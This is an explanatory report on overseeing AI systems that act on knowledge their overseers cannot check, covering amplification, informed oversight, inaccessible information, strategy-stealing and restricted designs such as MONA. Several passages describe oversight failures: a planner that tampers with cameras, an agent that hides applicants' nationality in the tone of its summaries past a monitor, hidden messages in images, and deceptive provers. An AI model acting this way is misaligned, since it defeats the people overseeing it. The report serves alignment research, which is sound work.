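# The competitive advantage of AI systems that act on knowledge no overseer can check

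## Background: supervising AI systems and staying competitive

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. Much of the work on it relies on supervision, in which someone judges what a system does and corrects it when it goes wrong. Supervision gets harder as systems learn things their supervisors do not know. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, argued that AI systems able to act on such knowledge would outcompete systems that act only on what people can check. If that is right, anyone who insists on checking is at a disadvantage, and competition pushes companies and governments toward systems that nobody can properly supervise.

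In this report, the *overseer* is the person, team or trusted AI system that evaluates another AI system's actions or answers. *Uncheckable knowledge* is anything an AI system uses to choose its actions that its overseer cannot verify in time without using too many resources. "Knowledge" here does not imply consciousness or belief. A chess program knows in this sense that a square is weak if information about that square is stored in its numbers and changes its moves.

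### Training by evaluation

Developers create a modern AI system through an automated search instead of writing out the rules by which it acts. They start with a very large formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a way to score the formula's output. They then search for parameter values that score well. In the usual method, gradient descent, a computer runs the formula, scores the output, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

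Training looks for the parameters that maximize the average score R(*a*) of the model's actions *a*. People care about each action's true value U(*a*), which the training procedure does not use. If two actions get the same score, training treats them alike, even if one is excellent and the other disastrous, so it cannot reward a difference that the overseer cannot detect.

In a board game, R and U coincide because the rules settle who won. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of a training scheme that Christiano devised, uses the example "Be a good personal assistant". No formula defines success at that task, so people have to judge it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that human judgment stops working as a training signal once a task is too complicated for a person to evaluate. Using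 a simpler stand-in for the real goal can lead to poor performance or to behavior nobody wanted.

A judge can evaluate either an AI system's results or its decisions. In a 2018 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Christiano used the example of an AI system that runs a company. People can ignore how it makes decisions and reward it when profits are high, or they can examine each proposed decision and reward the system only when they understand why the decision is good.

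Scoring a model by results lets it become better than its overseer, because the score doesn't depend on the overseer's judgment. The model can learn a pattern from millions of past cases that no manager noticed, and profits rise whether or not anyone can explain them. Christiano had serious safety concerns about this approach. If the score is the profit on the financial statement, nothing in the training separates an honest profit from a doctored statement. Scoring by understanding removes much of that danger, but the overseer's understanding then limits what the model can learn to do.

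### Amplification and distillation

Christiano's scheme, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is meant to raise that ceiling as the model improves. Issawiki's *My understanding of how IDA works* describes it with an overseer named Hugh. Hugh first rates actions himself, and those ratings are used to train a model, A0, that is better than a human at some things and worse at others. He then rates actions for the next model, A1, with several copies of A0 as assistants.

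Suppose Hugh has to rate a sixty-page contract that A1 drafted. Alone, he would skim it and judge it by its appearance. With help, he can give each copy of A0 a few clauses and ask what they would cost him if the deal failed, then give all the answers to one more copy and ask whether any clauses conflict. His rating is now roughly the one he would have given with much more time to think. Ratings of this quality are used to train A1, copies of A1 help him rate the actions of A2, and so on. *Amplification* is the step in which the overseer becomes more capable by consulting copies of an AI assistant. *Distillation* is the training that follows, which teaches one fast model to do what the slow team could do.

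Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a compact version of IDA that uses imitation instead of ratings. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. M is trained to imitate Amp(M). Improving M also improves Amp(M), so the training is repeated. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process would approach an enormous tree of humans, each consulting others below. Cotra compares IDA to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a search looks ahead from the network's first guesses to find stronger moves. The network then learns to guess those moves directly.

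In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano called it an open question whether the overseer can stay ahead of the AI system it supervises. He compared the arrangement to twenty people supervising one person who is very slightly smarter, with the twenty a single training step behind. The hope is that the twenty can divide the work of judging and together judge better than the one. Even so, he said, the process cannot train an AI system to make smarter decisions than the team would make. Some critics, he said, think that organizing twenty AI systems into an aligned team smarter than its members already requires a solution to the whole alignment problem. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the method learned complex behavior efficiently without an external score to learn from, but the experiments used algorithmic environments, where tasks divide into steps far more neatly than running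 a company does.

### The informed oversight problem

IDA depends on the idea that an overseer who is smarter than the system can evaluate it. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, illustrates a gap in that idea with very small examples.

A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an output *y* with true value U(*y*), and B gives it a reward B(*y*). The reward works as intended if B(*y*) is an *efficient* estimate of U(*y*) relative to A, which means roughly that A, using everything it knows, cannot predict any error in B's estimate. Then the output that A expects to earn the most reward is also the one it expects to be most valuable. If A knows of an error in B's estimate for some output, the reward A expects for that output differs from the value it expects, and training pushes A toward the reward.

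A can sometimes predict B's errors even when B is smarter. Suppose the task is to fill in part of a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, and the part is valuable only if it belongs to one of them. A solves the whole puzzle but hands in only a fragment. B is the better solver and can produce solutions of its own, but most of them do not match A's fragment, so B cannot tell whether the fragment is valuable. B would be able to tell if A had also handed in the rest of the grid.

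In another of the entry's examples, A must produce cat pictures with no message hidden in the pixels. B cannot tell which pictures contain messages, so B gives every picture the same score, and A has no incentive to leave the messages out. The clearest example uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to run forward and practically impossible to run backward. A can pick an input of the required form and submit the result, but B cannot recover the input, however clever B is.

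These puzzles are artificial, and they don't show how often the same thing happens in real work. They do show that general intelligence can't replace knowledge of the particular facts an action depends on. To reward an agent correctly, the overseer has to know what the agent knows about its action.

The natural remedy is for B to see A's working as well as its output. This is enough for the Sudoku, since B can look at the full grid. In general, as jessicat notes, B must then understand something about how A thinks. This is hard when A is a trained network, because its working is a mass of numbers. Asking the model to explain itself has limited value, because if it has learned a complicated regularity from its training data, there may be no short explanation that would let the overseer see it too.

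This line of research has kept the standard that an overseer should know everything the model knows. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the AI safety research podcast AXRP in 2021 that the aim is either to extract everything the model knows or to create an overseer who knows it all too. She described debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, as one efficient way to do this.

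An overseer who falls short of this standard can still stay safe by giving a low score to any action it does not understand. But then the model never learns to take actions that work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Amplification may later let the overseer understand those reasons, but by then a more capable model will have found better actions that work for even more obscure reasons.

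### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

Whether the loss matters depends on what everyone else is doing. A safer system is *competitive* if it performs about as well as the best alternative for about the same cost. The *alignment tax* is whatever performance, money or time people give up to make a system safe. Nobody has a reason to prefer the unsafe system if the tax is zero, but more people will prefer it as the tax rises.

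Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure, which includes more than arms races, is in some sense the only reason there is a problem at all. If property were perfectly secure, cautious people could live off their own land and resources and take things as slowly as they liked. But most resources are still unclaimed, and whoever develops technology faster gets more of them. He imagined two countries, one of them ten years ahead, and expected the leader to reach space first and claim more of what is there. He then qualified the claim. People also want nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI early even without a rival, and the problem might be a third as large without competition. In a later interview with AXRP, he said that if handing work to AI is very efficient and no alternative comes close, people who are uneasy about it have no good way to opt out.

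Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. A proposal can have one without the other. Trial-and-error training in elaborate simulated environments might produce an excellent system but take far too many resources, especially if the features that make the environment safe also make it harder to simulate. Imitating a human with AI assistants seems training competitive to Hubinger for general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. But the finished system will fall short on performance if hard problems need flashes of insight that no tree of humans consulting other humans can reproduce.

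For knowledge that no overseer can check, the second test, performance, matters more than training cost because a performance gap recurs every time the system acts. Developers pay the training cost before the system is deployed, and they can sometimes reduce it. For example, an overseer that costs ten times as much to run as the model adds no more than the model's own running cost if it evaluates one action in ten.

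Hubinger also rules out building nothing as a way to be safe. Building nothing causes no catastrophe, but it doesn't stop other people from building whatever they like. To be useful, a proposal has to be both aligned and competitive.

### The particle accelerator

Christiano's example for 80,000 Hours is an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good. If they refuse because they do not understand the argument, they are, in his words, "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" the AI could do.

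The accelerator is a fairly low-risk case, since a bad design will probably fail visibly when the physicists switch the machine on. At worst, they lose a great deal of money and learn something. Approving a design without being able to check it is much more dangerous when the harm would stay hidden, as with a security system that leaves a way in for an attacker. Refusal, however, rules out every design that relies on physics the overseer doesn't understand, including the good ones. That loss is permanent only if the overseer never catches up.

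Christiano used the example to introduce debate as a way to avoid the choice. A second AI system attacks the proposal, the first one answers, and a person who could never have assessed the physics decides which system won the argument. He imagined a judge who knows no calculus listening to two quantum physicists argue over the result of an accelerator experiment, and called the prospect "incredibly intimidating".

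The argument in Christiano's *Inaccessible Information*, published on June 3, 2020, developed over about four years. jessicat described informed oversight in March 2016, and the amplification paper and the accelerator example followed in 2018. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examined the premise that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one. *Inaccessible Information* gave a name to information that people can neither check directly nor reliably get from a model trained on what they can check, and argued that AI systems able to plan with it could outcompete humans.

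## What makes knowledge uncheckable, and which designs give it up

Christiano defines accessible information as the smallest set closed under two rules. Under the first, information is accessible if people can check it directly, with the help of other accessible information. Under the second, *transfer*, information Y is accessible if the simplest model that provides some accessible information X also provides Y. All other information is inaccessible.

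A set is closed if applying the rules to its members never produces anything outside it. The smallest closed set consists of what people can check unaided and everything the rules add when applied repeatedly until they produce nothing new. Requiring the smallest set keeps out claims whose only support is each other. If an auditor can confirm a company's ledger only from a bank letter, and the letter only from the ledger, neither is accessible.

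Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Her words show whether each prediction was right. To predict well, the model may build up a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can compare that picture with her thoughts. Transfer probably doesn't help, because a model would need extra machinery to describe her thoughts in terms people understand, and the simplest model that predicts her words would not have it.

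The same gap appears in more ordinary cases. People can read a financial statement without knowing how much money they really have, or look at a computer screen without knowing whether an attacker controls the computer. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of the laws of gravity, which a predictive model could rely on without ever outputting them.

Predictions about the distant future are a borderline case. A model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also be right about next year, just as an accurate physics simulation would still be right if it ran for longer. Christiano called this sort of transfer "dicey" and did not know whether long-term predictions are accessible.

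### Transfer that nobody can confirm

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Hubinger objected to the transfer rule because the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right might give false answers to all other questions, for instance by outputting whatever will satisfy its trainers. Christiano replied that he meant *correct* transfer. Neptune's weight, for example, is accessible if the model's answer is correct, or at least real evidence about the weight, so an answer of 100 kg does not make it accessible.

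He also sketched a more formal version, in which each question is a function *f* from possible worlds to answers, and R(*f*) is the question written in some code. The definition uses the simplest rule that turns R(*f*) into the true answer for every accessible question. A new question *f*\* is accessible by transfer if that rule gives the true answer to *f*\* for some input *r*\*.

Hubinger accepted this but doubted that it would help anyone. He argued that people who can't tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer would usually have to distrust everything they got by transfer, so even a correct answer would remain in a sense inaccessible.

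Hubinger's point matters for supervision because an overseer who has to approve an action needs to know *that* an answer is true, while Christiano's definition is about which true answers a model would give. Uncheckable knowledge is therefore a wider category than inaccessible information. It includes correct answers that nobody can confirm and facts that people could check with more money or time. Christiano acknowledged that some things are harder to check than others, but for simplicity he asked only whether anyone could test a claim even once during training.

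### Principle, cost and time

Some knowledge is uncheckable in principle. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, describes one form of this mathematically. Let R\* be the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the model's input resolves. The remainder splits into two parts:

1 − R\* = δ_r + δ_u

More information could remove δ_r, but nothing can remove δ_u, because δ_u comes from questions with no fixed right answer. Both are zero for a formal proof. A medical diagnosis has some δ_r, since more tests can help, while open-ended advice has some δ_u. Even when a question has a fixed right answer, people may be unable to check it. For example, Alice may have a definite thought that no one can observe, and no one can test what she would have done in circumstances that no experiment can create.

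Suspected errors are easier to confirm when there is something definite to check them against. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI systems that write medical notes, had a skeptical panel review suspected errors. The panel confirmed 32.2% of those in doses and measurements, which it could settle by looking at the text, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, which require a judgment about what the note should have contained. An earlier filter had removed some suspected errors, which may account for part of the difference.

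Other knowledge can be checked, but doing so is too slow or expensive. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) notes that checking code requires somewhere to run it, that engineering designs need expensive solvers or slow simulators, and that healthcare often needs costly human reviewers. Checking is easy only when it takes less knowledge than solving. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed Sudoku, but to check the date of an obscure treaty, you have to know the date or look it up. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a group of tasks like the treaty example, where verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

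The effort of checking matters most when the work is also new. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort on a task of size E as roughly (ν + c)E when no automatic check exists, where ν is the share of the work that is novel and c is the effort of verification per unit of work. Frontier research and product strategy are the hardest cases, because people have to both specify what they want and check what they get. Automatic checking lowers the effort per unit of work, but people still have to specify what they want.

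Timing can prevent a check that would otherwise be practical. Some actions take effect before a person can react. For these, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends automatic safeguards, along with checks before any serious step that can't be undone. Other actions take effect so slowly that the evidence arrives long after the decision.

### Results, reasoning and track records

An overseer can check an action by looking at its result, the reasoning for it, or the track record of the system that proposed it. The result is the best evidence when it is available and hard to fake. The overseer can check the reasoning before anyone acts. A track record lets the overseer trust a new answer without examining it, because earlier answers of the same kind were right.

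Bank regulators use two of these checks. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced 2011 guidance on the models that banks rely on. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak, describes validation as focusing on conceptual soundness, which is about the reasoning behind a model, and outcomes analysis, which is about how its predictions turned out.

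A track record is a poor check on a system that is rarely wrong. According to *The Verification Tax* (2026), the smallest error in a model's stated confidence that an ordinary audit can detect is about (Lε/M)^(1/3), where ε is the model's error rate, M is the number of cases with known answers, and L is a constant. If L is 1, M is 14,000, and the model is wrong 0.1% of the time, the audit can't detect a confidence error smaller than about 0.4%, which is four times the error rate. With the same L and M, the audit is of little use for any model with an error rate below about 0.85%, because the smallest confidence error it can detect is larger than the error rate.

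Track records also go out of date as the world changes. *The Verification Tax* estimates that an audit stays valid for months in medical AI and for hours in financial trading.

### Acting on knowledge without reporting it

A system can use a fact to choose its actions without being able to report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions work by tampering with the cameras. The model has the information that the footage would be false, because it needs that information to predict the footage, but the planner judges actions only by what the cameras are predicted to show.

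Getting such a model to report what it knows is a separate task and may be much harder. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of a model asked why Alice is coughing. If the cause is an exotic kind of nanobot and the people asking have no concept of one, the model may answer only that she is sick. The essay adds that training a model to give true explanations probably takes longer than training it for ability alone.

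### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, give a formal account of when one system can check another. A *prover* π receives a problem *x* and writes a solution π(*x*). A *verifier* *v* reads the solution and returns a score between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). The prover is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold:

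- **Completeness:** for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it, so *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in the same class of models, and every problem, if π′(*x*) is wrong then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

Soundness covers deceptive provers, which write wrong solutions designed to look right. Kirchner and colleagues take these from the same class as the honest prover to learn whether one system can trust another of a given size, architecture and training method. A verifier that catches every deceptive solution a small model can write may still be fooled by a larger model, so soundness has to be established again as models improve.

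They also prove a result about the game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can. If the prover can follow any deterministic rule, this game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness can both be achieved. Language models don't fit this assumption, because their outputs are partly random and they can't represent every possible rule.

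Real models and people also meet neither condition perfectly. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues ask that the honest prover usually be right, that the verifier accept most of the prover's correct solutions, and that the verifier rarely accept wrong ones produced by limited adversarial training. In their experiment on grade-school mathematics, training for correct answers alone made solutions harder to check.

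If soundness fails, uncheckable knowledge is dangerous because a deceptive system can get a bad plan approved. Failures of completeness instead create a competitive disadvantage, because the overseer rejects good plans that a less careful competitor can use.

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish *legibility*, whether a solution can be checked, from *explainability*, whether the system that produced it can be understood. A solution can be legible even if nobody could follow the process the model used to find it.

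### Four cases

Christiano uses the sense that code will be hard to maintain as an example of an intuition that people can't justify. An experienced programmer may be sure that some code will cause trouble, but can say little more than that such hunches have been right before. An AI system could have the same kind of intuition, learned from far more code. The trouble takes months or years to appear, and even then nobody knows how a different design would have fared. The only practical check is a track record, which requires someone to write down the predictions and compare them with later repair work.

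A trading signal can have a good record and no explanation. The famous case is Renaissance Technologies, the hedge fund founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. According to Physics World, it built an algorithm whose results even its builders sometimes didn't fully understand. Signals that "make no intuitive sense" are often the most lucrative, according to an account of the fund quoted on the finance blog A Wealth of Common Sense.

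Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested whether predictors of stock returns hold up better when researchers can explain them. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns, without a theory of why they would, and matched those to about 200 predictors from published research. After the period used to identify the predictors, the published ones kept 53% of their original returns and the unexplained ones 51%. Predictors that researchers had explained as a reward for risk did no better than unexplained ones, and if anything did worse.

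So a fund that insisted on a published explanation would have given up many signals that were nearly as good as the explained ones. But the search mostly found patterns that economists later explained, such as the effect of heavy investment by a company, which weakens the evidence for deep uncheckable knowledge. The track records also overstated how good the signals were, since about half of the return disappeared in both groups.

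A computer can check a proof even if no mathematician can see why it works. The proof checker, a simple program that confirms each step, can serve as the trusted overseer, so the prover's track record doesn't matter. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what people meant to prove. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes this as the remaining risk in every task where a machine can check all the output against a specification.

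When a plan's value shows only after decades, the result comes too late to guide the decision, and a track record of such plans would take several lifetimes to collect. Overseers must then judge the plan by its reasoning, which depends on predictions whose accuracy over short periods may or may not carry over to long ones. Christiano suggests asking instead whether the plan will leave people in a good position next year. But the answer may depend on facts that are just as hard to check, such as which technologies are valuable and whether someone is manipulating the people who judge. People may also need a long time to work out what they want from the distant future, so such plans are partly uncheckable in principle.

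### What different designs exclude

An oversight-restricted design lets an AI system act only on reasoning, steps or plans that its overseer can evaluate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Amplification and debate are meant to widen that area, while a restricted design keeps the system inside it.

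#### Step-by-step supervision

Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, ordinarily teaches an agent to take whatever step leads to the most reward over the whole task. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, instead trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its current step. That reward includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still make long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

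MONA excludes good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with MONA.

MONA sometimes excludes knowledge that people want excluded. In one experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries by describing the same finances more harshly for some applicants. The MONA agent got about the best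 score possible without using nationality. Both agents received the same rewards for each step, so rewarding the steps does not prevent this behavior if the final result can still shape earlier steps.

How much MONA excludes depends on how the overseer estimates usefulness. In the strictest version, overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. In a looser version, they estimate how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, which allows plans they can recognize as good but couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect the looser version to be the right choice in many cases. The overseer can also hand the estimate to a research team or a prediction market, which allows any plan those forecasters understand. But the forecasters might correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent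 will get it by cheating. If the overseer instead runs the whole plan in the real world and rewards the outcome, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and excludes nothing.

#### Readable reasoning

Another design requires the system to write out its reasoning in a form the overseer can follow. The system then can't act on knowledge that has no short explanation, such as the intuition about code, or knowledge that depends on concepts people lack. It can still act on a conclusion it reached by intuition if it can also find an argument the overseer can follow.

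The restriction works only if the written reasoning drives the action. In the loan experiment, the monitor read everything the model wrote and found almost nothing to penalize, yet nationality still determined the outcome.

#### Human sign-off

Under human sign-off, the system proposes an action and a person has to approve it. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that high-stakes fields would need this even if AI systems could verify their own work perfectly, because someone who understands the content has to take responsibility for using it.

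Requiring a person to sign off on each action rules out using knowledge that is useful only for a moment, such as a price difference that lasts a fraction of a second. It also rules out actions that are each worth less than the reviewer's time. Whether other knowledge can be used depends on the standard for approval. A manager who approves proposals based on the system's track record will accept an unexplained trading signal, but one who has to understand each proposal will reject it, along with a particle accelerator whose physics nobody can follow.

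#### Certificates

A certificate is an object, such as a computer-checkable proof, that lets a checker confirm an answer without following how the system found it. The system can use any intuition or alien concept in its search, provided that it ends with something the checker accepts. Kirchner and colleagues compare their setup to NP problems, where a proposed solution is quick to check even if it is very hard to find.

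Certificates exclude anything people can't state precisely enough for a checker, and true claims whose proofs take too much work to find. A certificate can confirm that a trading rule would have made money on past prices, but not that it will make money next year. It can prove that a program meets its specification without showing whether anyone will be able to maintain it.

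## The argument, premise by premise

Certificates, readable reasoning and human sign-off each rule out some plans that would have worked. Whether that puts anyone at risk depends on the argument in the fourth part of *Inaccessible Information*, where Christiano explains when hidden knowledge becomes a safety problem. He lists three conditions and draws a conclusion from them. With the conclusion as a fourth step, the argument runs:

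1. People care about facts they cannot check, so they cannot judge plans by checkable results alone.
2. Such facts are a competitive advantage. Anyone who can't take them into account loses to someone who can.
3. Some AI systems can use such facts to plan toward long-term goals that conflict with human flourishing.
4. Competition then shifts resources to those systems.

Christiano called the argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance that someone could find a flaw in it. He likes to write out a proof that a problem has no solution and then search it for a fatal mistake.

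### Caring about facts nobody can check

If people cared only about things they could check, they could ask an AI system for those things directly. Christiano gives the example of someone who cares only about life expectancy and can check predictions of it. That person could ask which actions lead to the longest life and then take them.

Most of what people want is different. Suppose a family puts a camera in a grandmother's room at a nursing home. They want her to be well, and the footage is only their way of finding out whether she is. If they paid the home for every smile on camera, the staff could earn it by teaching her to smile at the lens. Christiano expects this to become common, because if a lot goes on out of sight, hidden forces will probably distort the visible indicators. People care about what others feel as well as how they behave, and about places and times too distant to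 inspect. They also want to reach the right moral conclusions, which is different from being sure that they have.

Few people would dispute any of that. A better reply to premise 1 is that people don't have to act on these facts yet. A twenty-year-old who has no idea what she will want at sixty can still save money and look after her health. Similarly, humanity could use AI to stay safe and to gather what Christiano calls *flexible influence*, resources whose use people can decide later.

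### Plans A and A\*

This reply assumes that people can compete without knowing what they ultimately want. Let A be a plan that an AI system could use to bring about an arbitrary outcome, such as a universe full of paperclips. Christiano asks whether there is always a matching plan A\* that gets people what they want in the long run without putting them at a disadvantage in the meantime.

Suppose plan A is to buy mines, build chip factories, reinvest the profits for thirty years and then make paperclips. A\* could be to make the same purchases, reinvest the profits for the same thirty years and then let people decide what to do with the wealth. In his earlier essay on the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano wrote that an aligned AI system can copy an unaligned one exactly, except that the money goes into a different bank account.

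The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can always match a rival of similar size in this way. The name comes from game theory. Christiano imagines the aligned system finding its plan by the same procedure the unaligned system used, rather than by spying on it.

The assumption matters because of a result by Jessica Taylor, who also wrote the informed oversight examples under the name jessicat. In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, she considers a game in which *n* players each choose an action and the rules divide one unit of value among them, with no negative shares. The division may depend on a fact X that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, which means that if players swap actions, their shares swap too.

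Taylor proves that a coalition that knows the other players' strategies and contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the value, whatever X turns out to be. Here *k* is any whole number above 1.

To prove this for *k* = 100, suppose that unaligned AI systems make up 1% of the players and humans with aligned AI make up the other 99%. The humans divide into 99 groups, each as large as the group of unaligned systems. Each human group chooses its actions at random, independently of the others, with the same probabilities that the unaligned group uses. All 100 groups are the same size and play the same strategy in a symmetric game, so they have the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects 1/100 and the humans together expect 99/100. The humans don't need to know X or coordinate between groups.

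The result is about averages, so if the rules gave everything to one group, the humans would still lose everything one time in 100. The guarantee is also weaker for smaller majorities. A reader of Taylor's post found games in which a coalition of nearly two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half of the value.

Taylor raised a more practical difficulty. The best way to gain resources in the real world depends on where you are. A plan to mine the hill behind one house is useless to someone whose house has no hill. For the theorem to apply, an action has to be a general method for turning one's own situation into resources, and Taylor did not know how people could learn such a method by watching a rival.

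### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers misalignment the most important. If people can build very capable AI systems but cannot make them work for human goals, building one is a good strategy only for someone whose goals happen to match the system's.

Other failures would remain even if people solved alignment. Humans depend on ecosystems and can catch diseases, so an AI system could threaten them with an engineered plague, and they might have no equivalent threat. A small group could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. The majority couldn't copy that strategy, because it already has more than half. Simple ideologies may also be easier to spread than complicated values.

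People also want things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose humans control 99% of resources and spend a tenth of them on long-term influence, while unaligned AI systems spend all of their 1%. The AI systems then account for about 9% of the spending on long-term influence. Christiano thought this would be a one-time loss, and that a majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

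In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden observed that several of the eleven failures favor goals that are easy to check or simple to state. It is easier to build AI systems that pursue such goals, easier to build institutions around them, and easier for groups to coordinate on them. For example, a company can check whether its staff are meeting a sales target much more easily than whether they are improving customers' lives.

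Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 readers gave a probability that the assumption is good enough. Of these, 18 chose a figure below 50%, and the median was 28%. The respondents were forum readers who chose to answer, so the poll is evidence only that people familiar with the idea were divided and mostly doubtful.

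The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a harder case in *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk. Even if people can direct AI systems at any goal, some goals may be better suited to winning than others. He imagines "locusts" that want only to consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even for paperclips, would do the same. People couldn't persuade the locusts to stop, because burning resources is what the locusts want. Nobody knows whether burning resources would give such an advantage. If it did, better oversight would not remove it, because the disadvantage would come from having good values.

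### Serving the user's short-term preferences

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, made an objection that bears more directly on supervision. Christiano's proposals aim for AI systems that are *corrigible*, meaning roughly that they leave people informed, in control and able to correct them. In a comment on the strategy-stealing essay, Dai argued that corrigibility conflicts with long-term success because users misjudge what is valuable and cannot understand a very subtle strategy well enough to use it. An AI system that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that works out the user's real goals and plans with superhuman skill to achieve them. Unaligned systems could also exploit the mistakes.

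Dai later illustrated this with chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program may realize that it is getting better positions, but knowing this doesn't help unless they hand every move to a program of their own that plays to win. They then have to give up any preferences about how to win, such as keeping the queen on the board.

Christiano replied that he meant something closer to asking the AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of it, leaving the system to work out for itself which resources are worth having. He did not have in mind instructions like "Start a car company".

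This did not satisfy Dai, because Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences when discussing safety and broad ones when discussing competitiveness. Christiano answered that the narrow preferences applied to distillation, one step of training. The final deployed system would learn from an even smarter one, whose estimates of what resources are worth reflect everything that unaligned systems know. The deployed system would serve the preferences users would have on reflection, which may differ from those they would state today.

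That answer makes the system competitive by letting it use judgments that its users could not make themselves. Dai distinguished between *understanding* an action, which means being able to follow the reasons for it, and *evaluating* it, which means being able to run some procedure, with the help of AI assistants, that gives it a score. A system that takes only actions its users understand cannot match a superhuman strategy, so Dai concluded that Christiano must have evaluation in mind. That approach depends on the score being right.

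Dai and Christiano returned to this in 2020, in the comments on *Inaccessible Information*. Dai asked whether preferences on reflection might be inaccessible too. Christiano said yes, because they depend on how good a situation really is, which people may be unable to check. He added that if unaligned systems recognize that a resource is valuable and aligned systems don't, people have failed to build aligned AI that can compete.

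So even if A\* exists, it helps people only if they can recognize it. They may be able to confirm that plan A leads to paperclips but not that A\* leads to a good future. Postponing the decision about what to do with the future removes much of the difficulty, since nobody has to predict the next thousand years, but people still have to know whether they will be in a good position next year.

### The company run on A/B tests

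Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B tests on numbers that are easy to check, to show why uncheckable facts matter in competition. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to randomly chosen groups of customers and keeps the version with the better numbers.

Suppose this company sells subscriptions. It tries hiding the cancel button, sees fewer cancellations that month, and keeps the button hidden. It compares engineers who spend Fridays tidying the code with engineers who don't. The second group finishes more features that quarter, so the company stops the tidying. The company then closes its research laboratory in one region, finds no effect on sales within the test period, and closes its other laboratories.

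A company whose every decision passed its test could still, after a few years, have resentful customers, code that is impossible to maintain, nothing new to sell, and trouble with regulators. Christiano fears that people who rely on checkable indicators will lose to AI systems as quickly as this company would lose to its rivals.

The example could describe either side, though. An outcome-optimizing system rewarded for measurable results has the same weakness. If its score is monthly revenue, it will hide the cancel button too. A company whose experienced managers can override the metric might easily beat it. On this reading, the example is a warning about outcome-optimizing systems, and the careful overseer seems to have the advantage.

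The result changes if the score covers a longer period. Nobody can directly measure how hard code will be to maintain, but it affects five-year profit, which people can measure. Suppose an AI system learns from the histories of thousands of companies, with five-year profit as its score. Recognizing hard-to-maintain code would improve its score, so it can learn to do this even if nobody labels the code. It then keeps engineers tidying code on Fridays. An overseer who approves only decisions whose benefits can be demonstrated in advance would cancel the tidying. The restricted company now resembles the A/B-test company, and the outcome-optimizing system wins because of what it knows about the code.

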